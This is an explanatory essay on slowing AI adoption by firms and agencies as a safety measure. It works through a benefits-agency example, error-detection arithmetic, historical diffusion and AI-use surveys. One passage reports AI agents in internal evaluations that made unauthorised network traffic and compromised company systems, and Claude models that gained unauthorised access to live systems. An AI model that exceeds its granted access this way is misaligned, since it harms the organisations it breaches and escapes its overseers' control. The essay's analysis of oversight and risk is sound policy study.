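# Limiting how fast firms and government agencies adopt AI, as a safety measure

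## What a limit on adoption slows, and what it is meant to protect

Limiting the pace of AI adoption is a proposed safety measure in which firms and public bodies bring AI systems into their regular work more slowly than they otherwise would, so that people find errors while few cases depend on the systems. Adoption means that an organisation uses AI regularly in its own work, and is separate from a developer building or releasing a model. Diffusion is the spread of adoption across organisations and tasks. Exposure is the number of decisions, cases or people that an AI system affects in a given period, and a pace limit is any rule that restricts how fast exposure grows.

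The case for limiting the pace of AI adoption rests on a dilemma in technology policy that David Collingridge described in 1980. *The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on AI governance, applies it to AI. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so widespread that it is too hard to change. A pace limit is meant to extend the early period by keeping use small until the effects show.

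An agency might use an AI system to decide benefit claims. The system extracts figures from each applicant's documents, calculates an income and recommends granting or refusing the claim. Some recommendations will be wrong, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

### Research, release, adoption and authority

Several activities lie between a laboratory and a refused claim, and a rule can slow any one of them while leaving the others alone.

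The earliest stage is research and training, when a developer builds a more capable model. A rule at this stage might forbid training runs above a certain size. The agency would notice no change at first, because it would keep using the model it already had.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a limit at public release, the point at which a developer offers a model to outsiders. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants mandatory tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a system modeled on the technical inspections that aircraft must pass. If a release were blocked, neither the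 benefits agency nor anyone else outside the developer would get the new model.

Adoption starts when an agency runs real claims through a model already on the market. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion, and a review in the law journal Jotwell illustrates the difference with legal work. Creating the next language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to take up the tool in large numbers is diffusion. The three stages already move at different speeds. Chen (2026) points out in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* that actual use trails what the technology could do, because an organisation has to fit a system into its processes, check its quality and settle who is liable.

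Authority is what the system may do after adoption. The agency could use it to sort files, to recommend decisions that a caseworker signs, or to issue refusals that no official has looked at. Even if the number of claims is the same in each case, an error is most likely to reach the claimant when no official reviews the output. Limits on authority can therefore partly replace limits on volume. For example, an agency might let the system make recommendations on every claim but not issue refusals. This only helps if caseworkers check the recommendations, and a caseworker who signs a hundred an hour provides little protection.

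### The safety margin

What a pace limit is meant to protect is time, specifically the time in which people can find and repair an error before it does serious damage. The safety margin is a subtraction:

safety margin = available time − detection lag − correction lag

The available time runs from when an error first occurs until its harm becomes large or hard to undo. The detection lag runs from the first occurrence until someone able to act recognises the error, and the correction lag runs from then until the organisation has stopped or repaired it. If the two lags together are longer than the available time, the margin is negative and the correction comes too late to prevent serious harm.

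As an invented example, suppose the system miscalculates the income of people with irregular working hours, so the agency wrongly refuses 2 in every 100 claims. At 1,000 claims a week, that is 20 wrongful refusals a week. Suppose too that the agency can correct about 400 of these refusals before its appeals staff fall behind and claimants start losing their homes. The agency then has about 20 weeks to find and fix the error. If appeals reveal the pattern after 12 weeks and the repair takes another 4, it has about 4 weeks to spare.

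If the agency instead starts at 5,000 claims a week, it makes its 400th wrongful refusal after 4 weeks, while the two lags still add up to 16 weeks. The margin is minus 12 weeks, and by the time of the repair 1,600 households have gone without money the agency owed them.

The remedies are to slow use, which lengthens the available time, or to detect and repair faults faster. At 5,000 claims a week, caseworkers could find the pattern in 2 weeks by deciding a random sample of refusals again by hand. If the agency had also kept its old manual process ready, it could roll back (return to the earlier system or process after someone finds a fault) within a week. The lags would then total 3 weeks against an available 4, so the margin would be positive again at the higher volume.

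This arithmetic does not favour slowness as such. If the agency holds back volume, it loses whatever the system would have saved, while hand-checking takes caseworkers' hours, so the better remedy depends on which is cheaper and which the agency can count on. The argument for a pace limit is strongest for errors that nobody has thought to look for, since a sampling scheme that tests for known faults may miss them. Slower use gives some protection against such errors, but a small trial will probably miss a fault that affects one claim in 100,000, and a slow rollout lengthens the detection lag as well as the time available.

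Whether slowing adoption helps therefore depends on how people find out about harms. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing, where people learn more as use widens, from learning by waiting, where they learn more as time passes even if use stays the same. The benefits agency learns by doing when an appeal reveals a fault, and would learn by waiting if a university team discovered the same fault in the underlying model.

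The detection lag ends only when someone understands the problem and can act on it, which may be long after the first signs. In May 2026, OpenAI engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that the company was running in internal training and security evaluations. They did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July. By then, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), the agents had compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The lag was about two months, and some of the evidence was available for much of that time. The paper defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or constrain the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". In effect, this requires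 a positive safety margin and a person with the power to use it.

### Four forms of pace limit, and who can set them

Pace limits come in four basic forms. The rules in the table are examples for the benefits agency, and the last column lists the bodies best placed to impose each form, though most of these bodies could impose several.

| Form | Rule at the benefits agency | Who could set it |
|---|---|---|
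| Delay before first use | No live claims for six months after purchase, while staff test the system on closed cases | A legislature; an agency head; a union contract with a notice period |
| Cap on volume | At most 500 claims a week | A manager; an insurer that covers only a set number of automated decisions |
| Stage gates | One office, then five, then all, with an auditor's sign-off before each step | An agency head; a regulator; a legislature; an insurer |
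| Limit on growth per period | Weekly claims may rise by no more than 10% a month | A manager; a regulator |

A delay is the easiest limit to write down and enforce, but it does not slow adoption after it ends. An agency that waits six months and then moves every claim to AI at once has the same exposure as one that never waited. It is safer only if testing during the delay found a problem.

A cap holds exposure at a fixed level while it is in force. Firms have voluntarily set caps at zero. *Is it time to hit the pause button on AI?*, by Marcus and Rempel Garner, reports that several large Wall Street banks barred staff from using ChatGPT at work in early 2023, and that a source inside JPMorgan cited compliance concerns.

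In a staged rollout, use widens step by step, and each step depends on the results of the one before. A stage gate is the test, evidence or sign-off that an organisation requires before the next step. Drug regulation is the usual model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Michelle Rempel Garner, a Canadian member of parliament, cited it in an essay, noting that new medicines go to small trials first, and to larger ones only after regulators have seen enough evidence of safety. Hospitals have applied a similar approach to software. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Digital Health Frontier Column* describes a process in which an executive-led group must approve every clinical AI application before staff may use it. The group looks at patient safety, user training and the fit with existing work, among other things, and had reviewed more than 100 applications within a year. This process has a single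 gate before first use, and a full staged rollout would add more as use widens.

A limit on growth allows use to rise gradually but prevents sudden jumps. If the limit is 10% a month, an agency that starts by handling 500 claims a week with AI can handle at most about 1,570 a week after a year, and needs roughly two years to approach 5,000. Koh and Sanguanmoo study an adaptive version, in which the regulator adjusts the limit in response to new evidence about the technology.

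Who sets the rule matters about as much as its form. A manager can impose a cap in an afternoon and lift it just as fast, for instance when a backlog builds up. An agency head can bind every office. Regulators and legislatures can bind organisations that would rather not comply, but they act slowly and need some way to inspect. Insurers work through price and exclusions, and one might decline to cover losses from automated refusals until the agency produces test results. A union contract can require notice and bargaining before an employer changes how caseworkers do their jobs, often to protect the jobs as well as the claimants.

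Protecting jobs is a separate reason for wanting slower adoption. In Chen's economic model, slow diffusion gives institutions time to absorb displaced workers, while fast diffusion can set off a spiral of falling wages and falling demand. A rule designed to protect jobs would be based on employment effects, so it might allow a system that replaced no workers but made terrible decisions.

### How this differs from a pause on research

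The best-known proposal to slow AI did not restrict adoption. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 31,000 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) the institute explained that the pause applied to a very small group of developers and did not cover the use of systems already on the market. A benefits agency could therefore have moved all its claims to GPT-4 in a week without violating the pause. A limit on adoption would slow the agency's move but let the laboratories train any system.

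A month earlier, Marcus and Rempel Garner had proposed a course between the status quo and an outright ban. Controlled research would continue, but large-scale deployment would pause until governments had a safety framework. They were thinking of chatbots that companies make available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, so their pause would mostly affect public release. Nearly the same reasoning applies to adoption.

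The argument about research has changed since then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because people could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He wrote that the question was always "What would you do with the extra time?" He now wants companies to slow the growth of capabilities without halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. His question about the extra time also applies to adoption. An agency that delays for six months without testing anything gains only what others learn in that time.

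People who prefer to limit the use of AI rather than its training point out that use is easier to observe. An agency can count the claims its AI system processes and an auditor can check the count, whereas a training run happens inside a company that has strong reasons to keep the details private.

Decisions about using AI also depend less on what others do than decisions about developing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each AI company can slow its own work but none can slow the others. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives a stylised example of two countries racing to build superintelligent AI. If one builds it, the chance of human extinction is 50% or 60%, depending on which country it is. If both hold back, the chance is 10%. Holding back then makes sense for either country only if it expects the other to do the same. The head of a benefits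 agency can hold back without this problem, because no rival agency is competing to handle the same claims. A private firm is less free, because a competitor may take its customers while it waits.

The third attraction is that organisations can often reverse adoption. An agency can return to manual processing and decide the affected claims again, but only if it still employs enough caseworkers, and a corrected decision does not give an evicted family its home back. However, Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of work by the economist Joshua Gans, treats the ability to undo a rollout as a reason to go faster, because people can then act on what they learn from real use.

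Slower uptake would have precedents. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists nuclear energy, fracking and genetically modified food among valuable technologies whose research or uptake went far more slowly than it could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. Grace was arguing for restraint in AI research, but several of her examples are about use.

Some opponents of research bans would rather speed up detection. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. These measures are compatible with a pace limit and, in the arithmetic above, have some of the same effect. Others thought the 2023 letter described the wrong dangers. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* agreed that misinformation, effects on labour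 and safety were risks, but not in the way the letter implied. People who expect most of the harm to come from ordinary use have a reason to regulate it.

Those who fear loss of control reply that this misses the main danger. The OpenAI agents did their damage during internal training and evaluation, before any customer could adopt them. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control over AI systems. Carlsmith argues for what he calls capability restraint because researchers need enough time at each stage of development to make the next generation of systems safe. Slower adoption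 by a benefits agency does not give them that time. The critics are right about this, and a limit on the pace of adoption has to be justified by the errors it catches in everyday use.

Two objections remain even if one accepts that narrower aim. The first is leakage, meaning that the use a rule prevents in one place may reappear elsewhere, often under weaker safeguards. Caseworkers barred from using the agency's system, for example, might paste claimants' files into a chatbot on their own phones. The second is that if the system would have made fewer mistakes than the people it assists, every month of delay leaves claimants with worse decisions.

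## How fast AI spreads through organisations, and what already slows it

A limit on adoption is worthwhile only if AI would otherwise spread faster than people can find its errors. Most earlier technologies spread slowly, for reasons that had little to do with safety, and some researchers expect AI to as well.

### The S-shaped curve

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. A few organisations try the technology early, most follow within a fairly short period, and the last ones take their time. Economists describe this with the logistic function:

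X(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here X(t) is the share of possible adopters that have adopted by time t, t0 is the date when half of them have, and k sets the speed. While X is small, the number of adopters multiplies by about e^k each year, which is 2.4 when k = 0.88. The share rises fastest at t0, at a rate of k/4 a year, which is 22 percentage points for the same k.

When X is 10%, the term e^(−k(t − t0)) equals 9, so t is about 2.2/k years before the midpoint. X reaches 90% the same length of time after the midpoint, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/k years. That is five years if k is 0.88, and ten years if k is half as large.

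Each type of pace limit changes a different part of the curve. Suppose 10% of a country's benefits offices use AI today and k is 0.88.

| Rule | Effect on the curve | Offices using AI after 2.5 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | 50% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| No new adopters for one year | t0 moves a year later | 29% | 79% | Almost 100% |
| Speed limit | k falls to 0.44 | 25% | 50% | 90% |
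| Cap at 40% of offices | Ceiling falls from 100% to 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The delay makes offices start later but doesn't spread out their starts, so about 22% still start in the busiest year. The speed limit halves that figure to 11% and pushes the midpoint of adoption back by two and a half years. The cap has no effect for the first two years, until use reaches 40%. Under stage gates, adoption rises in steps, because each gate acts as a cap until the offices pass its test. The overall pace depends on how long they take to pass.

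All these figures count offices, so an office that puts one claim a week through AI counts as much as one that puts every claim through it. Exposure, however, depends on how many claims go through AI. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes how intensively adopters use them. The logistic formula is a reasonable guide to how many organisations will adopt a technology, but a poor one to how much they will rely on it.

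### What slowed earlier technologies

The best-known study of such curves is about hybrid corn, which seed producers breed by crossing different strains. It yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn, yet some American farmers adopted it more than a decade after others. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to each of 132 districts in 31 states and summarised the differences between them with three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it went and where it levelled off. The curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in every district, according to Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*.

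Griliches's later article, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), dated the start of adoption from the year when farmers planted hybrids on 10% of an area's corn land. Parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama only after 1948. Southern farmers started later partly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to sell most. Once good seed was on sale, the speed of adoption depended largely on how much a farmer stood to gain. On Griliches's scale, a slope of 1.00 (k = 1) means that adoption took four years to rise from 12% to 88%, and a slope of 0.5 means that it took eight. Profit also affected the share of land that farmers eventually planted with hybrids. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where hybrids paid only on better or irrigated land,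 use levelled off at 30 to 60%.

Almost no farmer planted the whole crop with hybrids the first time. Farmers doubted that the new seed was any good, so they staged the rollout themselves, without any rule requiring it. They tried the seed on part of their land and could judge the harvest before planting more.

Stokey also reviews a 1961 study by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who followed 12 innovations among larger firms in coal, steel, brewing and railways. All but one of the innovations involved buying heavy equipment. The time it took for half of the firms to adopt an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. Innovations spread faster when they were more profitable and more slowly when they needed a larger investment.

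Factories took far longer to switch from steam to electricity. Devine (1983) calculates that electric motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of power in American manufacturing at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. If adoption followed a logistic curve, that rise implies a growth rate (k) of about 0.14 per year, at which going from 10% to 90% would take more than 30 years.

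David and Wright attribute the slow start of factory electrification mainly to old factories that still worked. Their owners had built them around steam or water power, with heavy shafts and belts that carried motion to the machines, and scrapping them did not pay. Many owners instead added electric motors to turn sections of the existing shafts. The large gains came when firms built new plants in which each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, they could use lighter single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order of the work. Cheaper power and heavy investment in the 1920s made this worthwhile. After three decades of slow growth, manufacturing productivity rose by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

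Comparisons across countries measure a different delay, from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) extended the model to 25 technologies and estimated 42 years. The latest update, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), found an average of 41 years for 31 technologies, but recent technologies arrived much sooner. The average lag was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation mobile networks. The mobile figure somewhat overstates the change because it counts everyone living within reach of a network, whether or not they used it.

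No single bottleneck explains these lags. Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies accounted for about 58% of the variation and differences between countries for about 28%, when they considered each alone. The general obstacles they list include missing skills, missing infrastructure and the need to reorganise a business around the new technology. Even after the technologies arrived, developing economies used them about half as intensively as rich ones did.

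### How many organisations use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past fortnight. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the share was about 10% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the new wording raised the share to about 18%.

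Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's chart of the Census data, shows the share still rising, from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on October 4, 2026. If every business eventually adopts AI, that rise implies a k of about 0.5 a year. The older series, which asked a narrower question, gives nearly the same value. At that rate, half of American businesses would be using AI by about the end of 2028, and going from 10% to 90% would take nearly nine years.

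That projection depends heavily on the ceiling, which nobody can determine from the early part of the curve. If only half of all businesses ever find a use for AI, the same data imply a k of about 0.7, and adoption is already halfway to that ceiling.

Large firms are much more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent surveys in October and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Use also varies by industry. In early May the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

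Use by public bodies is harder to measure. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI projects, but these don't count the cases each project affects. A tool that drafts press releases may count the same as one that scores every benefit claim. Averages across government would also hide large differences between agencies, since some, such as the Pentagon, are trying to adopt AI quickly.

### Why the figures differ

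Other surveys of the same economy find far higher AI adoption. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census figures with a survey of workers and a survey of business executives. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, recalculates the Bureau's figure to give larger employers more weight. The results below all date from around the end of 2025.

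| What the figure measures | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in any business function | 18% | Allen |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | Allen |
| US workers who used it for work every day in the past week | 12% | Allen |
| US workforce employed at firms that have adopted AI, according to executives | 78% | Allen |

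Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because some surveys count firms and others count workers. Around 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ over half of the workforce. Counting every firm equally therefore gives a lower estimate than counting workers.

Allen believes that such differences in sampling and units mainly explain why the estimates vary, but they cannot explain all of the variation. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the executives' figure. Wording and the choice of respondent probably explain much of the rest. Allen notes that executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than other respondents do, and may also feel pressure to report it. About one in ten respondents to the Census survey did not know whether their business used AI.

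The surveys also differ in how much use they require before counting someone as a user. A worker who depends on a chatbot all day is in both the 41% and the 12%, but one who tried it once is only in the 41%. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of firms actively used AI, while the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

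*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau now asks about, which include marketing, finance and human resources.

None of these surveys measures how exposed people are to important decisions made with AI, which is what matters for a pace limit. A bank that uses AI only to assess loan applications has adopted it in one function, but the system may affect every applicant, while a marketing agency could use AI in ten functions without deciding anything important about a member of the public.

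### The argument that friction is already enough

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI from its spread, and expect its effects on the economy and society to take decades to unfold. They argue that safety concerns already slow AI's adoption in high-stakes work, and that organisations change slowly everywhere else.

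Narayanan and Kapoor draw their evidence on high-stakes work from a list of about 50 ways in which organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as to estimate the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of the systems used statistical methods that are decades old, typically regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because developers find it hard to test a complex model under all the conditions in which it will operate. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop for a similar reason. Each round of driving produced data for improving the cars, but developers could not safely make the next round much larger than the last.

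In ordinary office work, the argument that AI spreads slowly rests on habit and organisation. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most did so rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that more people took up generative AI in its first two years than bought a personal computer in its first three, but they point out that computers were expensive and that a buyer may have used one for many more hours. They expect large gains only after firms reorganise their work, as happened with electric motors.

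*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to the essay, agrees that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical, but argues that the essay understates how large AI's impact will be.

Regulation is part of what slows AI adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's rules for high-risk AI, and they want new rules wherever new high-stakes uses appear. Slow adoption in medicine is therefore partly evidence that legal limits work, so it cannot show that such limits are unnecessary.

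### What the recent evidence adds

Newer figures support the claim that most use of AI is still shallow, but they give less support to the idea that it will stay shallow for decades. In the year to November 2025, the share of American workers who used generative AI for work rose by almost a third, from about 31% to 41%. Daily use grew at the same rate, so people were coming to rely on AI about as quickly as others were trying it.

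Firms have also become better at predicting their own adoption. In the third quarter of 2023, American businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using it within six months, and just over 21% were. TechInformed reported these comparisons from a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Businesses apparently underestimated the obstacles in 2023, but by 2026 the obstacles no longer kept adoption below what businesses had planned.

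Strict regulation has not kept whole industries behind in adopting AI. The share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% between November 2025 and early October 2026, according to Kent Applied, a faster rise than across all businesses. AI use in finance also remains well above the average. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim could still hold, because it concerns high-stakes tasks rather than industries. A clinic counts as an adopter whether it uses AI to write appointment reminders or to decide which patients to see first, so the surveys can't be used to tell whether AI is moving into the dangerous tasks or spreading only through safer ones.

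Ordinary software updates fit the argument less well. An agency's email or case-management supplier can add an AI feature in a routine update and switch it on for the whole workforce overnight. The agency buys no equipment and may never review the feature as it would a new system.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish availability from use. A product can reach everyone instantly, they write, but people still need time to change how they work and to learn what to avoid. Their argument is strong for an assistant that waits for someone to type a question, but weaker for a feature that runs by itself, such as an AI summary at the top of each claimant's file. A busy caseworker will start reading the summary instead of the file, and the agency can go from relying on AI for no claims to relying on it for nearly all of them within days.

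The surveys could easily miss such jumps. A manager who does not know that an update contained AI will answer that the business does not use it. Managers can also be unaware of AI that employees use on their own initiative. Allen cites surveys from 2023 and 2024 in which workers were using AI without management's knowledge or approval, though he doubts that this still explains much of the gap between the estimates.

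### Whether friction falls where risk is highest

The historical studies give little reason to expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes would do the most harm. Corn farmers and factory owners held back when switching would have been unprofitable. They would have borne most of the loss from a bad decision themselves, so self-interest gave them reason to be cautious. A benefits agency keeps the savings from automation, while claimants bear most of the harm from wrongful refusals, so the agency has less reason to wait than the farmers had.

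Mansfield found that firms were slower to adopt heavy equipment because they had to commit a lot of money before they saw any benefit. An organisation can start using a language model for the price of a subscription, and it pays much the same whether staff use the model to polish emails or to assess claims. Connecting AI to an old claims system costs more, but the extra cost depends on the state of the agency's software, not on how much a wrong answer could harm a claimant.

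The largest organisations adopt AI soonest and tend to handle the most cases, so exposure can grow faster than the number of adopters. They can also more easily afford testing and legal review, which partly offsets the added risk.

Regulation is the only source of friction that people have deliberately designed to reduce risk, and it does so unevenly. To show why complex models are hard to test, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool performed well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Safety concerns did not keep the tool out of hospitals, and the fault emerged when it was used on patients. In finance, Narayanan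 and Kapoor observe, new trading curbs followed the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading may have played a part.

Friction is also weakest after an organisation has done the hard work of adopting AI, which is when a pace limit would matter most. Once a benefits agency has connected an AI system to its claims database, trained its caseworkers and run 500 claims a week without an obvious problem, it can move to 5,000 by changing a setting. By contrast, a farmer who liked the results of one field still had to wait a year for the next harvest.

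## How slower growth in use limits the harm from undiscovered errors

When a benefits agency has run 500 claims a week through an AI system without an obvious problem, its managers know something about the system's error rate, though perhaps less than they think. They learn more as the number of claims processed increases. The harm from any remaining fault depends largely on how fast use is growing when the fault first shows.

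### What a clean record proves

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n uses is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call the reverse reading the rule of three: if no failure appears in n uses, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had operated on more than 30 patients.

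After handling 6,000 claims without a failure, at 500 a week for twelve weeks, the agency can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. If it then moves to 5,000 claims a week, a rate just under that limit would produce two or three failures a week. The twelve-week record does not make such a rate likely, but it cannot rule it out.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 200 of the 6,000 claimants work irregular hours, the limit for them is 3/200, or 1.5%. A fault that affects only these claimants could be 30 times as common among them as the overall limit suggests.

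Measuring the rate of very rare failures can take an impractical amount of testing. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, estimates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. To show that the cars were 20% safer than people, with a reasonable chance of detecting the difference, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

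Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. They recommended other test methods, pilot studies and regulation that changes as evidence comes in. A regulator who accepts this has to allow some cars on the road before knowing how safe they are, and has to decide how many.

### What happens between the first failure and the repair

A hypothetical national agency handles 100,000 claims and renewals a day. It could put all of them through a new AI system from the first day, or begin with 1,000 a day. The system has a fault that makes one use in 10,000 fail, and each failure is visible when it happens.

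By the rule of three, the agency needs about 30,000 uses to be 95% sure of seeing the fault. That takes 30 days at 1,000 uses a day and about seven hours at 100,000. Either way, those uses include about three failures on average. If staff then take 14 days to recognise and repair the problem, the slow rollout adds 14,000 uses and about 1.4 failures in that time, while the fast one adds 1.4 million uses and about 140 failures.

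A slower rollout therefore does little to reduce the number of failures needed to reveal a fault, but it greatly reduces the number that occur during the detection and correction lags. If caseworkers must see five failures before they suspect the software, claimants will suffer those five however fast the rollout is. They take about 50 days to occur in the slow rollout and 12 hours in the fast one.

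Use was constant in that example, but in most rollouts it keeps rising while staff investigate. Suppose the total number of uses to date doubles every d days. Failures to date then double at the same pace. If the two lags together last L days, a fault that has struck once will on average have struck this many times by the time staff repair it:

total failures ≈ 2^(L/d)

With a lag of 14 days, the total is about 1.4 if use doubles every four weeks, 4 if it doubles every week, and 128 if it doubles every two days. The total does not depend on the failure rate, because a rarer fault takes longer to appear and use has grown proportionally by then. This is the best argument for limiting growth in particular, because the limit works even if no one knows how common the undiscovered faults are. The formula overstates the harm once use approaches its ceiling and stops doubling.

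*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how engineers have used similar reasoning to decide how fast to expand the use of an aircraft. Flight tests before certification might cover about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million. No test programme can justify confidence in a whole lifetime of flights, but tests can justify confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without failures, they support confidence in the next six with a larger fleet.

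In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how much further operation a record of safe operation can justify. They start from an assessor's belief, before any operation, that the system contains no dangerous fault, and make the most pessimistic assumption about everything else. If that belief is 92%, a period of safe operation supports 95% confidence that five times as much further operation will also be safe. For a fleet of constant size, two safe months would support that confidence for the next ten.

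A growing fleet uses up that allowance sooner. If vehicles join at a steady rate, a clean year covers only about another year and a half. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years, which would cover ten more years if the fleet stayed the same size. Adding ten vehicles a month cuts that period to ten months. Adding three a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps it above 15 months. Bishop and colleagues treat this period as a time buffer for decision makers, much like the safety margin.

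Most of the confidence in these figures comes from the initial belief, which the clean record raises only from 92% to 95%. An assessor who starts at 67% gets 90% confidence in a further stretch no longer than the first. Bishop and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify a high initial belief for complex machine-learning systems on public roads, and a language model that reads benefit claims is not much simpler. Their results are more useful for showing how expansion shrinks the buffer than for estimating its size.

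### Frequent, rare and delayed errors

How much slower growth helps depends on the kind of error. The table shows the same calculation for four errors, again with 14 days from the first visible failure to the repair.

| Fault | Wait for a 95% chance of a visible failure, at 1,000 uses a day | The same at 100,000 a day | Further failures before repair, at 1,000 a day | The same at 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
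| 1 in 50, visible at once | 4 hours | 2 minutes | 280 | 28,000 |
| 1 in 10,000, visible at once | 30 days | 7 hours | 1.4 | 140 |
| 1 in 1 million, visible at once | 8 years | 30 days | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 10,000, visible after 90 days | 120 days | 90 days | 10 | 1,040 |

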